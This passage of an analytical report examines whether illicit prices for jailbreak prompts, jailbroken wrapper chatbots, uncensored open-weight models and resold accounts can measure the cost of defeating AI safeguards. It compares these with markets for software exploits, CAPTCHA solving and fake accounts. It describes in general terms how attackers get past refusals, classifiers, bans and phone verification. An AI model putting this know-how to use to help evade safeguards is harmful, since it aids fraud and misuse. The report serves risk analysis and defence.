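# Inferring the cost of defeating AI safeguards from illicit market prices

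## What circumvention cost is and what is for sale

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, try to stop customers from using those models to write malware, run frauds or plan weapons. Any measure a provider uses for that purpose is a safeguard. People sell ways around safeguards on criminal forums, on the messaging service Telegram and partly on the open web. They offer jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse), chatbots without restrictions, and access to other people's accounts. Their advertisements list prices, which raises the question of whether a $50 price for a working jailbreak means that the safeguard provides $50 of protection.

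Circumvention cost is the total money, time, skill and risk it takes for an attacker to get harmful help from a safeguarded model. A $50 purchase price does not measure this by itself, because it is what one buyer pays for one part of the job, often after someone else has done the hardest part. That price may be most of the circumvention cost or very little of it, depending on what the seller has supplied and which safeguards the buyer still has to get past.

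### Model safeguards and account controls

Model safeguards act on content. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs separate filters, called classifiers, on the model's inputs and outputs. Account controls act on users, through payment and identity checks, regional blocks, usage monitoring and bans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both kinds of defence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes refusal training and content monitoring as the most common safeguards, and also includes detecting and banning malicious users.

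Account controls can be quite demanding, and most of the rules described here do not depend on what the user types. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began asking some users for a government-issued identity document (Business Today, *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude*, 2026). The company's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists grounds for a ban that include repeated breaches of the usage policy, being under 18, and opening an account from a country where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the regional block to any firm more than half owned by companies based in such a country, such as China, wherever the firm operates.

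In practice, requests caught by filters can lead to bans. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that must argue, with evidence, that misuse of its AI assistant poses little risk. The developer's classifiers block harmful requests and log them. Repeated incidents bring a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. An attacker who probes such filters therefore loses accounts through failed attempts.

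### What an attacker has to spend

Researchers have measured discovery cost, the cost of first finding a working method, better than any other component. AISI timed how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most harmful requests in a domain, in two models released six months apart. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness for one model, and more than seven hours and a new attack for the other. AISI expects a novice would need far longer for the second model.

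For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of the same kind of search. Its staff built a toolkit that automatically recombined known jailbreak components, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, and calculated what an attacker with that toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The toolkit defeated the weakest model's safeguards in every tested domain for $58. It found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. That estimate covers only attacks that recombine known components. By late 2025, AISI's experts, who can also invent attacks, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

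Circumvention also requires upkeep, because providers patch the jailbreaks they learn about. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that does so every 24 hours. Against such a developer, someone who finds a universal jailbreak might get only a few useful answers before it stops working. Few attackers can assume that a method will last, and one whose project takes months has to keep finding or buying replacements for patched jailbreaks and banned accounts. This upkeep seems to burden real users. The security firm ReliaQuest reviewed criminal forums for *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* and found many participants giving up the best commercial models for weaker ones that behave predictably.

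A jailbreak is also useless without an account to send it from. Getting access may require only a spare email address, or it may require a convincing false identity. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this difficulty separately. Their main red team (people paid to attack a system to test it) keeps its accounts throughout, but each time a real user would have lost one, the testers add time to that attacker's score. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

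A less obvious drawback of jailbreaking is that the model may comply but reason badly. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks cut a model's usefulness by as much as 91 percent. The loss looks much smaller for capable recent models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average drop in benchmark performance of 33.1 percent for a weaker Claude model and 7.7 percent for a stronger one.

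The risk of being caught is the hardest component to estimate, partly because it varies so much between people. A fraudster who loses an account opens another, but one report to the police could stop somebody planning an attack with a weapon and send them to prison. Buyers also risk dealing with a swindler or a police officer.

### Whose cost, and cost of what

Finding a jailbreak is expensive but copying it is nearly free, so the first person to use a method faces a much higher cost than the thousandth. Suppose an expert who values their time at $200 an hour spends seven hours on a new jailbreak, making the discovery cost $1,400. If the expert then sells the text to a thousand people at $50 each, each buyer gets past the same model safeguards for $50 plus the cost of an account, the upkeep and the risk. How far the price falls below the cost of discovery depends on the number of buyers and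 on competition between sellers.

Neither figure measures harm. The same $50 prompt might produce a slightly better phishing email or serious help with a pathogen. A safeguard's protective value is the harm prevented because some people give up, fail or get caught. That value can be very large even where circumvention is cheap, if would-be misusers are easily put off, and close to zero where circumvention is expensive but everyone who wants to cause harm is rich and determined.

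The price also differs from the buyer's willingness to pay. A buyer who pays $50 might have paid $5,000, so the sale shows only that the method was worth at least $50 to that person. Sales records also omit the people the safeguard stopped, who saw the price and left.

### The four kinds of goods

Security firms that monitor this trade describe a similar range of products. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) lists packs of prompts, repackaged chatbots, installations of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), stolen accounts and hijacked keys. These products fall into four kinds, which differ in the safeguards they defeat.

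| What the buyer gets | Model safeguards | Account controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak prompt | Gets past them until the provider patches the method | Leaves them in place; the buyer needs an account |
| Wrapper service | The operator gets past them, if a commercial model lies underneath | The operator deals with them on the buyer's behalf |
| Uncensored model | No commercial provider's safeguards are involved | No commercial provider's controls are involved |
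| Resold access | Usually leaves them in place | Gets past them until the provider closes the account |

A jailbreak prompt is only text, so the buyer supplies the account and risks a ban. Its price comes closest to the $50 in the opening question. ReliaQuest found prompts for several leading commercial models still circulating, although tighter safeguards had made those models less reliable for criminal work.

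Wrapper services are paid chatbots that pass each request to someone else's model, usually with added instructions. A subscription may therefore cover a jailbreak, its upkeep, an account and an interface, with no obvious way to divide the fee among them. A service's name doesn't help identify what the fee covers. The creator of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, shut it down in August 2023, but Rapid7 found later services using the name that share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial models. Other wrappers run on open-weight models, and their subscribers may not know that they aren't paying for circumvention of a commercial safeguard.

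An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered to remove the refusals its developer trained in, which AISI says basic techniques can do cheaply. A commercial provider's safeguards do not have to be defeated, because the requests never reach a provider that could filter them, log them or ban the user. Nobody can patch copies already downloaded. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, reports that a search of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The copies sit in other people's accounts, so removing an original does not remove the model.

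Users of uncensored models give up quality. AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months, but an older model is good enough for many frauds. Not all users are attackers. Among 1,643 software projects built on uncensored models, 10a Labs classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, which included general chatbots and document tools. A fee for a hosted uncensored model is thus the price of a substitute for a jailbroken commercial model, and many who pay it may have no interest in causing harm.

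Resold access means the use of a commercial model through stolen, shared or fraudulently opened accounts, or through the keys that let a program charge its requests to an account. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum sellers offering such keys for several major models at once. Resold access defeats account controls, so people who have been banned by the provider or who live in a blocked country can use the model. Other buyers only want a discount. Refusal training and filters normally still apply, but an exception may be emerging in providers' programmes that give vetted security staff more freedom for legitimate work. ReliaQuest saw offers of accounts in those programmes, which would also loosen some model safeguards, but it could not fully verify the offers.

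Some of these goods are complements and others are substitutes. An attacker who wants a jailbroken commercial model and has no safe account needs both a prompt and resold access, so the two prices add up. An uncensored model replaces both. An attacker who cares only about the answer will take the cheapest adequate route, and FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. A safeguard on one model can therefore be expensive to defeat and still add little to what such an attacker spends.

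### Why risk analysts want the number

Analysts commonly break their estimates of harm from AI misuse into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses four: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Circumvention cost directly affects the first three, because higher costs discourage some actors, slow others and leave some attempts unfinished. When nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, they disagreed far more about AI's effect on the first two of these, and on the damage, than about its effect on probabilities.

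Clymer and colleagues show how the cost of evading safeguards enters such a calculation. In their model, the expected annual harm with a safeguarded assistant available is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the probability of success for somebody who invests time t, and f(t) describes how much time would-be misusers are willing to invest. Subtracting the harm expected with no assistant at all gives the assistant's contribution. Safeguards work by shifting p(t). If an attacker can make Q useful requests a day to an unprotected model, then r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion.

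Suppose that a project needs 100 requests and the attacker can make five a day. With an unprotected model, the project would take 20 days. If evasion adds 30 days, the attacker finishes on day 50, and anyone who gives up before then never finishes. Now suppose that someone starts selling a universal jailbreak for $50, and that it works immediately and keeps working. E(r) shrinks to the time it takes to find the seller, and the risk rises almost to that of the unprotected model. In this risk model, a low price for a dependable jailbreak would be a bad sign, even though the $50 does not measure the safeguard's worth.

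The calculation counts time, so an analyst who wants to use prices in it must decide how many hours of effort $50 replaces. It covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues themselves call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Better inputs would have practical uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on acceptable misuse risk should be based on expected harm, so that outsiders can compare and audit companies. It calibrates a model for cyberattacks with public incident data, but finds too little evidence on biological risk to support a numerical estimate.

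Most of the evidence now comes from expert judgement and paid testing. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how a developer can use red-team results in the calculation above to estimate overall risk. Testers cannot lawfully buy a stolen identity or break into a customer's account, however, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for illegal routes. They also worry that contractors may grow bored or hold shares in the company whose product they are attacking. FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures reflect the difficulty of the search with its own toolkit and are not market prices.

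Market evidence is appealing because it comes from real adversaries spending real money and because it covers illegal routes. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that lets its red team buy jailbreaks as a criminal would, and that itself buys any jailbreak whose black-market price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. This purchasing rule depends on the advertised price being close to what a buyer would have to spend to get a jailbreak that works. Among the firms that read the advertisements, Rapid7 calls the prices "indicative, not definitive", and Sophos has not validated many of the sellers' claims.

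## How a price relates to the cost of getting past a safeguard

The idea that a market price can measure security comes from research on ordinary software. Customers could not tell secure products from insecure ones, so companies had little commercial reason to build secure ones. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed a measure that companies could advertise, the "cost to break", which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. Cryptographers already estimated the least an adversary would have to spend on equipment to crack a code, and Schechter wanted a market to supply the equivalent number for software.

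He described two ways to estimate the cost to break. A company that wants to measure a competitor's product offers a reward for the first working exploit, a technique or program that takes advantage of a flaw. If somebody sells it one for $100, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $100. To measure its own product, the company offers a fixed reward for every new flaw, repairs each one reported, and waits for the reports to stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward should have done so by then, which puts the cost to break at or above the reward.

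In *Vulnerability markets*, a talk he gave in December 2005, the Dresden security researcher Rainer Böhme called the existing trade in information about flaws "neither structured nor liquid". The organiser, the Chaos Computer Club, advertised the talk in *Vulnerability markets* (2005) as a journey to a hypothetical world where the ratings company S&P quotes a daily index of how hard an operating system's core is to break. In a 2006 paper, *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Böhme warned that people were using the term "vulnerability market" for a broad range of arrangements.

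What a price means depends on how the market works. Brokers, for example, bought reports of flaws and passed them to subscribers, whose annual fee was more than ten times what the broker paid for one report. Both the fee and the payment to the finder were market prices, but neither was the cost of finding the flaw. Böhme thought more highly of exploit derivatives, contracts that pay out if someone breaks a named product by a set date. Their price would promptly reflect how likely traders thought a break was, which is information that no criminal forum has been designed to produce.

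*The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), a Financial Cryptography blog post that quotes Böhme's analysis, used a black-market price to illustrate the blogger's earlier suggestion that the price of a vulnerability could stand in for the strength of a system's security. Around 1 December 2005, an unnamed person found a serious flaw in how Windows handled a type of image file. By the middle of the month, according to an analyst at the security firm Kaspersky Labs, two or three competing groups seemed to be selling an exploit for $4,000. But that was the price each buyer paid, and no one outside the groups knew how many buyers there were or what the original finder had spent.

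### When a price would equal the cost

Inferring from a $50 jailbreak that a safeguard costs $50 to defeat requires four assumptions. The first is that sellers compete, so none of them can charge much more than their costs. The second is that the jailbreak works. The third is that buyers can tell it works, so a reliable method does not have to sell at the price of a worthless one. The fourth is that the jailbreak only gets past the safeguard, so buyers are not paying for anything else.

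Even in a competitive market, the price of a jailbreak may not reflect the cost of finding it. Competition pushes a price towards the cost of supplying one more customer, which for a jailbreak is close to nothing once the method exists. A seller who spent $12,000 finding a method cannot count on recovering the money if a rival copies the text and charges less. The price will reflect discovery cost only if sellers compete to find methods and can then keep them secret. A seller who has a secret method and no competitors can charge whatever buyers will pay, which may be far above the cost of finding the method.

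Exploit sellers seem to reuse methods often. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied seven years of advertisements on a Russian criminal forum and found 89 exploits on sale for 57 distinct vulnerabilities. When sellers put an existing exploit into a new package, they did so within about six months in three quarters of cases. Some sellers may have been reusing their own work, so the figures do not show how much rivals copied one another.

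Goods that don't work were less of a problem for Schechter, because his buyer would check them. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004), a detailed reply to Schechter, describes how the finder submits a program that demonstrates the flaw and a trusted third party verifies it before paying. Someone buying a jailbreak from a stranger on Telegram rarely has such protection. Any money they lose to fake offers comes on top of the advertised asking price.

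Whether a jailbreak "works" is also a matter of degree. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full account of FAR.AI's tests, counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one domain. A seller who says a prompt works may mean only that it worked once, or that it worked last week. Even a genuine product can stop working before the sale goes through. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who tried to sell two software flaws legally, told a reporter that the maker had fixed one of them before he could complete the deal (Redmondmag, *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws*, 2007).

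Buyers have trouble judging quality because a seller who describes a method fully has given it away. The exploit sellers in Allodi's study could partly solve this by citing a software flaw's number in a public catalogue, which let buyers look up what the flaw allowed without seeing the exploit. In a sample of 19 advertisements, about half of those that cited a catalogue number showed signs of real trades, compared with one of the five that gave no description. Jailbreak sellers have no equally established catalogue to cite. A subscription chatbot avoids part of this problem because customers can try it without seeing the prompt behind it. Where buyers cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality, and sellers of reliable methods may leave the open market.

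The last premise, that the good serves only one purpose, fails for most subscriptions. Allodi splits the minimum cost of a package of exploits into the cost of the exploits themselves, the cost of developing the rest of the package, and the cost of deploying and maintaining it. Standalone exploits involve almost none of the last two costs. Exploit kits, which criminals rent, come with a web interface and often a server. Despite these extras, the kits were cheaper on average, at about $690 for a three-week rental compared with about $2,970 to buy a standalone package. The kits also averaged nearly seven exploits each, and the standalone packages only one or two.

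Dividing the average price by the average number of exploits gives roughly $100 per exploit in a kit and $2,000 per standalone exploit. The gap is partly because kits are rented and standalone exploits are bought. Allodi also suggests that the rental business drastically reduces the cost of developing and deploying each exploit. Across all packages, he found no significant association between price and the number of exploits. A per-model figure calculated by dividing a subscription fee by the number of jailbroken models on offer would be no better founded.

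### A break-even price

The price of a subscription to a jailbroken chatbot depends on more than the cost of discovering the jailbreak. Suppose a seller spends F dollars discovering a jailbreak and uses it to run a chatbot for n subscribers, who each pay p dollars a month. The jailbreak stops working after T months. Serving each subscriber costs m dollars a month, which covers the underlying model and the accounts needed to reach it. The seller also wants a margin of r dollars per subscriber per month, for the risk of arrest and for profit.

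Over the life of the jailbreak the seller takes in npT dollars. That has to cover the discovery cost, the serving costs and the margin:

npT = F + nT(m + r)

Dividing both sides by nT gives the break-even monthly price:

p = F/(nT) + m + r

With F = $12,000, n = 200 and T = 3, each subscriber's share of the discovery cost is $20 a month. Adding $15 for serving costs and a $5 margin gives a price of $40. The table compares this case with four others, all with invented numbers.

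| Case | F | n | T (months) | m | r | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly discovery | $12,000 | 200 | 3 | $15 | $5 | $40 |
| Few subscribers | $12,000 | 20 | 3 | $15 | $5 | $220 |
| Copied method | $0 | 200 | 3 | $15 | $25 | $40 |
| Harder safeguard, bigger market | $60,000 | 1,000 | 3 | $15 | $5 | $40 |
| Faster patching | $12,000 | 200 | 1 | $15 | $5 | $80 |

A price of $40 is consistent with a discovery cost of $12,000, $60,000 or nothing. A seller who copied the method charges the same as the one who found it and keeps the $20 a month that would otherwise have paid for discovery. Customers can't tell the two apart. The safeguard in the second row is as hard to defeat as the one in the first, but the price is more than five times as high because only 20 people share the cost.

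Better information about the business would not fully solve the problem. Suppose an analyst sees the $40 price and learns that the service has 200 subscribers, that its method lasts three months and that serving each subscriber costs $15 a month. The seller then has $25 left from each of 600 monthly payments, or $15,000 in total. The seller could have spent $12,000 of this on discovery and kept $3,000 as margin, or spent nothing on discovery and kept all $15,000, and the analyst cannot tell which without knowing r.

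Faster patching is a more encouraging case for learning from prices, because the price doubles when the provider makes a useful improvement. However, the improvement makes the service more expensive to maintain without making a jailbreak any harder to find. If the seller has to find a replacement every time the provider patches a method, F is a recurring expense, and the service spends F/T on discovery each month.

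The formula treats the number of subscribers, n, as constant and unrelated to T, but a popular service sends more requests for the provider to notice, so a larger n may well mean a smaller T. The formula also gives the price a seller would need to expect before starting the search. Once the seller has spent the money, any price that more than covers the serving cost and the compensation for risk is better than closing down. A seller who misjudged the market may therefore charge less than the break-even price for as long as the current method lasts.

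### The bounds that survive

A working offer caps what a buyer has to spend in cash. If a $40 monthly subscription gives an attacker the harmful help they want, nobody who can buy it needs to pay more than $40 a month for that help. The cap lasts only while the method works, and it leaves out other burdens on the buyer, such as the risk of being caught and the effort of reaching the seller. Allodi needed about six months, and some proficiency in Russian, to gain admission to the forum he studied. For a buyer with no criminal contacts, getting in could be a much greater obstacle than the price.

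The same offer does not cap the cost of discovery, as the $60,000 case shows. Schechter's purchase comes closer because his buyer requires the finder to sign a confidentiality agreement and not resell the exploit, so one payment has to make the whole search worthwhile. Ozment doubted that anything could reliably prevent resale. A finder could take the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals, truthfully advertising it as reported but not yet repaired.

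Expected revenue sets a different limit. Someone who searches for a jailbreak in order to sell it, and who behaves rationally, will not spend more on the search than they expect to earn from it. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, derived a version of this for a thief who uses one secret exploit against a series of similar victims. In their model, the value of the exploit to the thief is

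V = (sL − cZ)/d

where s is the probability that a theft succeeds, L is the value of what the thief takes, c is the probability of conviction, Z is the punishment expressed in dollars, and d is the probability that each use exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. The top line is the expected profit from one theft. Dividing by d adds up the profits from all the thefts the thief can expect to commit before someone fixes the flaw.

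Suppose a theft succeeds half the time and yields $10,000 when it does, and the thief faces a 1 percent chance of a punishment equivalent to $100,000. The expected profit is $5,000 minus $1,000, or $4,000 per theft. If each theft has a 10 percent chance of exposing the flaw it relies on, the exploit lasts for ten thefts on average and is worth $40,000. A thief who expects to spend more than that on finding the flaw would expect to lose money. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the exploit's value to $20,000, even if the flaw is just as easy to find.

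The same reasoning applies to someone who sells copies of a jailbreak prompt. If each copy brings in $50 after costs and each sale has a 1 percent chance of leading to a patch, the seller can expect to earn $5,000 before the method is patched. That is the most they should have been willing to spend finding it. For a subscription service, the equivalent ceiling is nT(p − m), the $15,000 calculated above.

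An analyst needs to know how many people pay and for how long to use this bound, and advertisements seldom give reliable figures for either. If a service charges $40 a month and costs $15 a month per subscriber to run, 20 subscribers for three months could cover at most $1,500 in discovery costs, while 1,000 subscribers for a year could cover $300,000. The bound also depends on what the seller expected to earn, so an overoptimistic seller may have spent more than the service ever earned. It also assumes that the finder wanted to make money from sales. Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists and business competitors benefit from the damage itself, so what they are prepared to spend need not depend on what they can steal. The bound also doesn't apply to someone who looks for a jailbreak for private use or for fun.

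Neither a high price nor the absence of an offer sets a minimum on what an attacker must spend. In the case with few subscribers, an attacker may avoid the $220 price by getting the method from a friend or finding one alone. Ozment notes that any user can discover a software flaw by chance, at no cost. Skill also matters. When Timm and colleagues combined known jailbreak components at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks for the weakest model, compared with 385 of 500 when experts chose the combinations. The experts' time also costs money, but an attacker who already has the expertise may get past the safeguard for much less than the seller's typical customer pays.

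An absence of offers may mean only that selling would be unprofitable. In the earlier example, a seller who spends $12,000 on discovery needs to charge 200 subscribers $40 a month. If those customers can do most of what they want with a free uncensored model, they may refuse to pay more than $30 for the better one. In that case, no rational seller would offer it, but a single attacker with $12,000 and a strong reason to want the better model could still pay for the search. Sellers may also have found a method already and be offering it privately, where analysts will not see it.

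Schechter's unclaimed reward supports a lower bound because someone has publicly committed to buy. In an illicit market, people who could find a jailbreak may have no reason to expect a buyer. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) makes the general point that unless people have an incentive to develop and report exploits, nobody learns how insecure a system is.

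Even a standing reward gives only an approximate floor. It has to compensate finders for the trouble and risk of reporting as well as for the search, and Ozment adds that finders could agree to stay silent until the reward rises. Finders who expect to earn more by using the flaw will not report it.

AI companies run similar programmes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic researchers asked participants for a universal jailbreak that would get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight harmful questions in detail. Participants also reported how long they had spent developing their attempts, which is more direct evidence of discovery cost than any price. When counting attack attempts, the researchers excluded users whose requests the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, because they might have joined for reasons other than attacking the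 model. Ozment raised a similar concern in 2004, that people might sign up as testers just to get free software.

### Free methods and moving prices

A free jailbreak may have taken a lot of work to find. The AISI expert who needed more than seven hours to defeat a model could have published the result for free. Many people who find software flaws give them away. Ozment describes analysts who report flaws without payment because they enjoy the work or want the reputation.

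Free methods make later discoveries cheaper. Timm and colleagues built their toolkit from 67 components, most of which they adapted from published research, public code and online communities. Their estimates of $58 for the weakest model and $278 for the next weakest therefore exclude whatever other people spent inventing those components. The researchers expected exact copies of widely circulated prompts to work less well, but an attacker could still benefit from the underlying ideas without paying to develop them, even after the original wording stopped working.

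Publication can also eliminate an exploit's market price. A seller on the forum that Allodi studied tried to charge $3,000 for a Windows exploit, but the administrators blocked the sale. One explained that the exploit was already public, or would be by the next day. Blocking the sale did not change how secure Windows was.

Demand can also move prices. In the break-even example, if a news story brought the service another 200 subscribers, each person's share of the discovery cost would fall from $20 to $10, and the break-even price would fall to $30. But if the seller had no competitors, the extra demand could let them charge more.

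It is hard to tell how much of a price rise comes from better defences and how much from greater demand. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, a blog post by a company with a stake in the subject, reports that the highest prices brokers offer for software exploits rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million. Tools for finding flaws improved over the same period, and AISLE concludes that the most valuable discoveries have not become a commodity. That may be right, but the price could also have risen because there were more buyers or because they had more money.

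Official prices affect illicit prices because wrapper services and sellers of stolen access depend on commercial models. If a provider cut its charges and a wrapper's serving cost fell from $15 to $5, the wrapper's $40 subscription could drop to $30 with the safeguard unchanged. A cheaper official subscription would also give customers less reason to buy stolen access at a discount.

Police action, by contrast, usually raises the price. An arrest might lead the remaining sellers to demand a margin of $15 instead of $5, which would raise the price to $50. It could also remove a supplier on whom many sellers depend. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes online crime as a loose federation of specialists who sell one another components, and argues that disrupting these dependencies can undermine whole operations. If the police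 closed a major source of stolen accounts, the price of a jailbroken chatbot might jump even though the jailbreak was no harder to find.

Prices for related goods do not necessarily move together. On Allodi's forum, the price of exploit kits fell over the years while the price of malware packages containing exploits rose. He had only six packages of each kind, so the trends are uncertain. Still, an analyst who followed only one of these products would have reached a conclusion about whether attacks were getting cheaper that depended on which one they chose.

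## Black-market prices that have measured a defence before

Researchers have used illicit prices to measure defences, with some success. The best-documented cases involve the checks websites use to stop people from opening fake accounts in bulk. These checks are account controls, like an AI company's identity checks and bans.

### CAPTCHAs and the price of labour

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, usually a picture of distorted letters, that a website sets to check that a visitor is a person and not a program. By 2010 spammers could pay companies that hired people to solve the puzzles for them. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested eight of these services over about five months, sending each a puzzle every five minutes. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand solutions. Most got 86 to 89 percent right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

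The researchers then worked out the cost of a useful answer. If a service charges $2 per thousand answers and 70 percent are correct and on time, a thousand useful answers cost $2/0.70, or $2.86. The best choice depended on how long the customer could wait. For someone who needed answers within eight seconds, the $20 service was better value than one that charged $2.

The price was a good measure mainly because every solution took somebody a few seconds of new work. A program that solved the puzzles automatically would have been more like a jailbreak, expensive to develop and almost free to reuse. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 program with 30 percent accuracy would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than hiring people at $0.50 per thousand, and websites could change their puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service had experimented with such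 programs and told the researchers, "It is a big waste of time." Because the work was largely done by people, the price depended on wages and the seller's margin. That margin could be large, since the same owner said half his revenue was profit.

The price also rose when a defence changed. In December 2009 Microsoft added a puzzle to one of its sites in which visitors had to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Five weeks later, one service began solving it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. In the researchers' tests, its workers spent 2.3 times as long on the new puzzle as on ordinary ones.

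Prices could also fall for reasons unrelated to the puzzles. Workers commonly earned up to $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 and about $0.75 in 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. CAPTCHAs had become cheaper to defeat because labour was cheaper, not because anyone had found a flaw in them. Some services charged far more than others because popular spamming software connected only to them. When an independent developer wrote an add-on that connected one such program to a cheaper service, the cost of solving fell by more than 90%.

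Motoyama and colleagues used the price of solving CAPTCHAs to estimate how quickly a website has to catch spammers. At $1 per thousand, one CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. An earlier study had estimated that a spam email earned about a thousandth of a cent, so a new account had to send about 100 messages to pay for its CAPTCHA. A site that closed accounts before they sent that many would make the spam unprofitable. The researchers warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study of a different kind of spam.

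### Flat prices for dead Twitter accounts

A fake account costs more to produce than a solved puzzle because the seller has to get past several checks. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues tracked 27 sellers of Twitter accounts from June 2012 to April 2013, with Twitter's permission. They bought from the main sellers about every two weeks and received about 120,000 accounts in 140 orders. The median price was 4 cents per account, and individual sellers' prices hardly changed.

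The researchers used the purchases to estimate how much one defence, email confirmation, added to the price of an account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. Email accounts sold for $5 or $6 per thousand, which leaves about $11 of the difference for the work of responding to the confirmation message. Only five of the 27 sellers failed to confirm addresses, so some of that $11 may reflect other differences between sellers.

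The researchers had used their purchases to build a program that recognised the sellers' accounts. Near the end of the study, Twitter used it to suspend an estimated 95 percent of those accounts, including unsold ones. Prices did not rise appreciably, but of the 14,067 accounts the researchers ordered immediately afterwards, 90 percent were already suspended when they arrived.

A working account would then have cost 40 cents, assuming the median price of 4 cents and no replacements from the seller. Two weeks later, the researchers bought 6,879 more accounts and found 54 percent suspended, which would put the cost at about 9 cents. The advertisements alone would not have shown the jump in cost or the sellers' partial recovery.

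Stockpiling can also delay price changes. Sellers typically held accounts for a month before selling them, so a new barrier to registration might not affect the price until the old stock ran out.

### Phone-verified Google accounts

When Motoyama and colleagues wrote their paper, Google was already asking some new users to confirm a phone number. They noted that Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand, had become hard to find at any price. The market later recovered, and Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues studied it for ten months for *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014). They bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

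The accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, and the researchers put the premium over unverified accounts at 10 to 100 times. However, the unverified accounts whose prices they list, at $5 and $8 per thousand, came from Mail.ru and Yahoo, so part of the premium may reflect how useful a Google account was to buyers. The Twitter researchers saw advertisements that priced both kinds of account for one company, Facebook, at $0.45 to $1.50 each with phone verification and $0.10 without it, but they did not buy any to see whether they worked.

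During the Google study, prices fell by 30 to 40 percent, except among sellers who charged more than $150 per thousand. The fall coincided with heavy abuse of free internet phone services. Sellers who combined two of these services could get enough phone numbers for 25 accounts by solving one CAPTCHA. This method produced 60 to 80 percent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

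In January Google blocked the numbers that people could get this way. It also limited other known internet phone numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts and found that the most abused carrier supplied 12 percent of the numbers, down from 80 percent. Some sellers had moved to internet phone services the researchers had not seen before. Thomas and colleagues recommend watching prices for early warning that a defence is failing.

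The warning was real, but it greatly understated the problem. At the study's price for human CAPTCHA solving, $0.70 per thousand, the labour to get enough phone numbers for 1,000 accounts would have cost about 3 cents, compared with $140 to $420 per thousand for SIM cards. The phone check had become almost free to pass, yet buyers were still paying at least $85 per thousand accounts. Sellers had other costs, such as internet addresses and the CAPTCHAs on Google's own sign-up page, but they probably kept much of the saving.

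Prices of finished accounts can also expose a mistake in an engineer's estimate. An engineer who assumes that every fake account needs its own phone number will overestimate the attacker's costs, because one number can verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this error. Suppose a number costs K dollars and supports up to m accounts, and each account has other costs of c dollars. The average cost of an account is K + c if each has its own number, and K/m + c if the attacker uses every number for m accounts. With K = $0.20, c = $0.02 and m = 5, the average cost falls from $0.22 to $0.06.

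Maleki and colleagues used published prices for phone verification and found that assuming one number per account overstated costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest accounts were priced too low for each to have had its own number, so sellers must have been reusing numbers.

### A daily index of text-message verification

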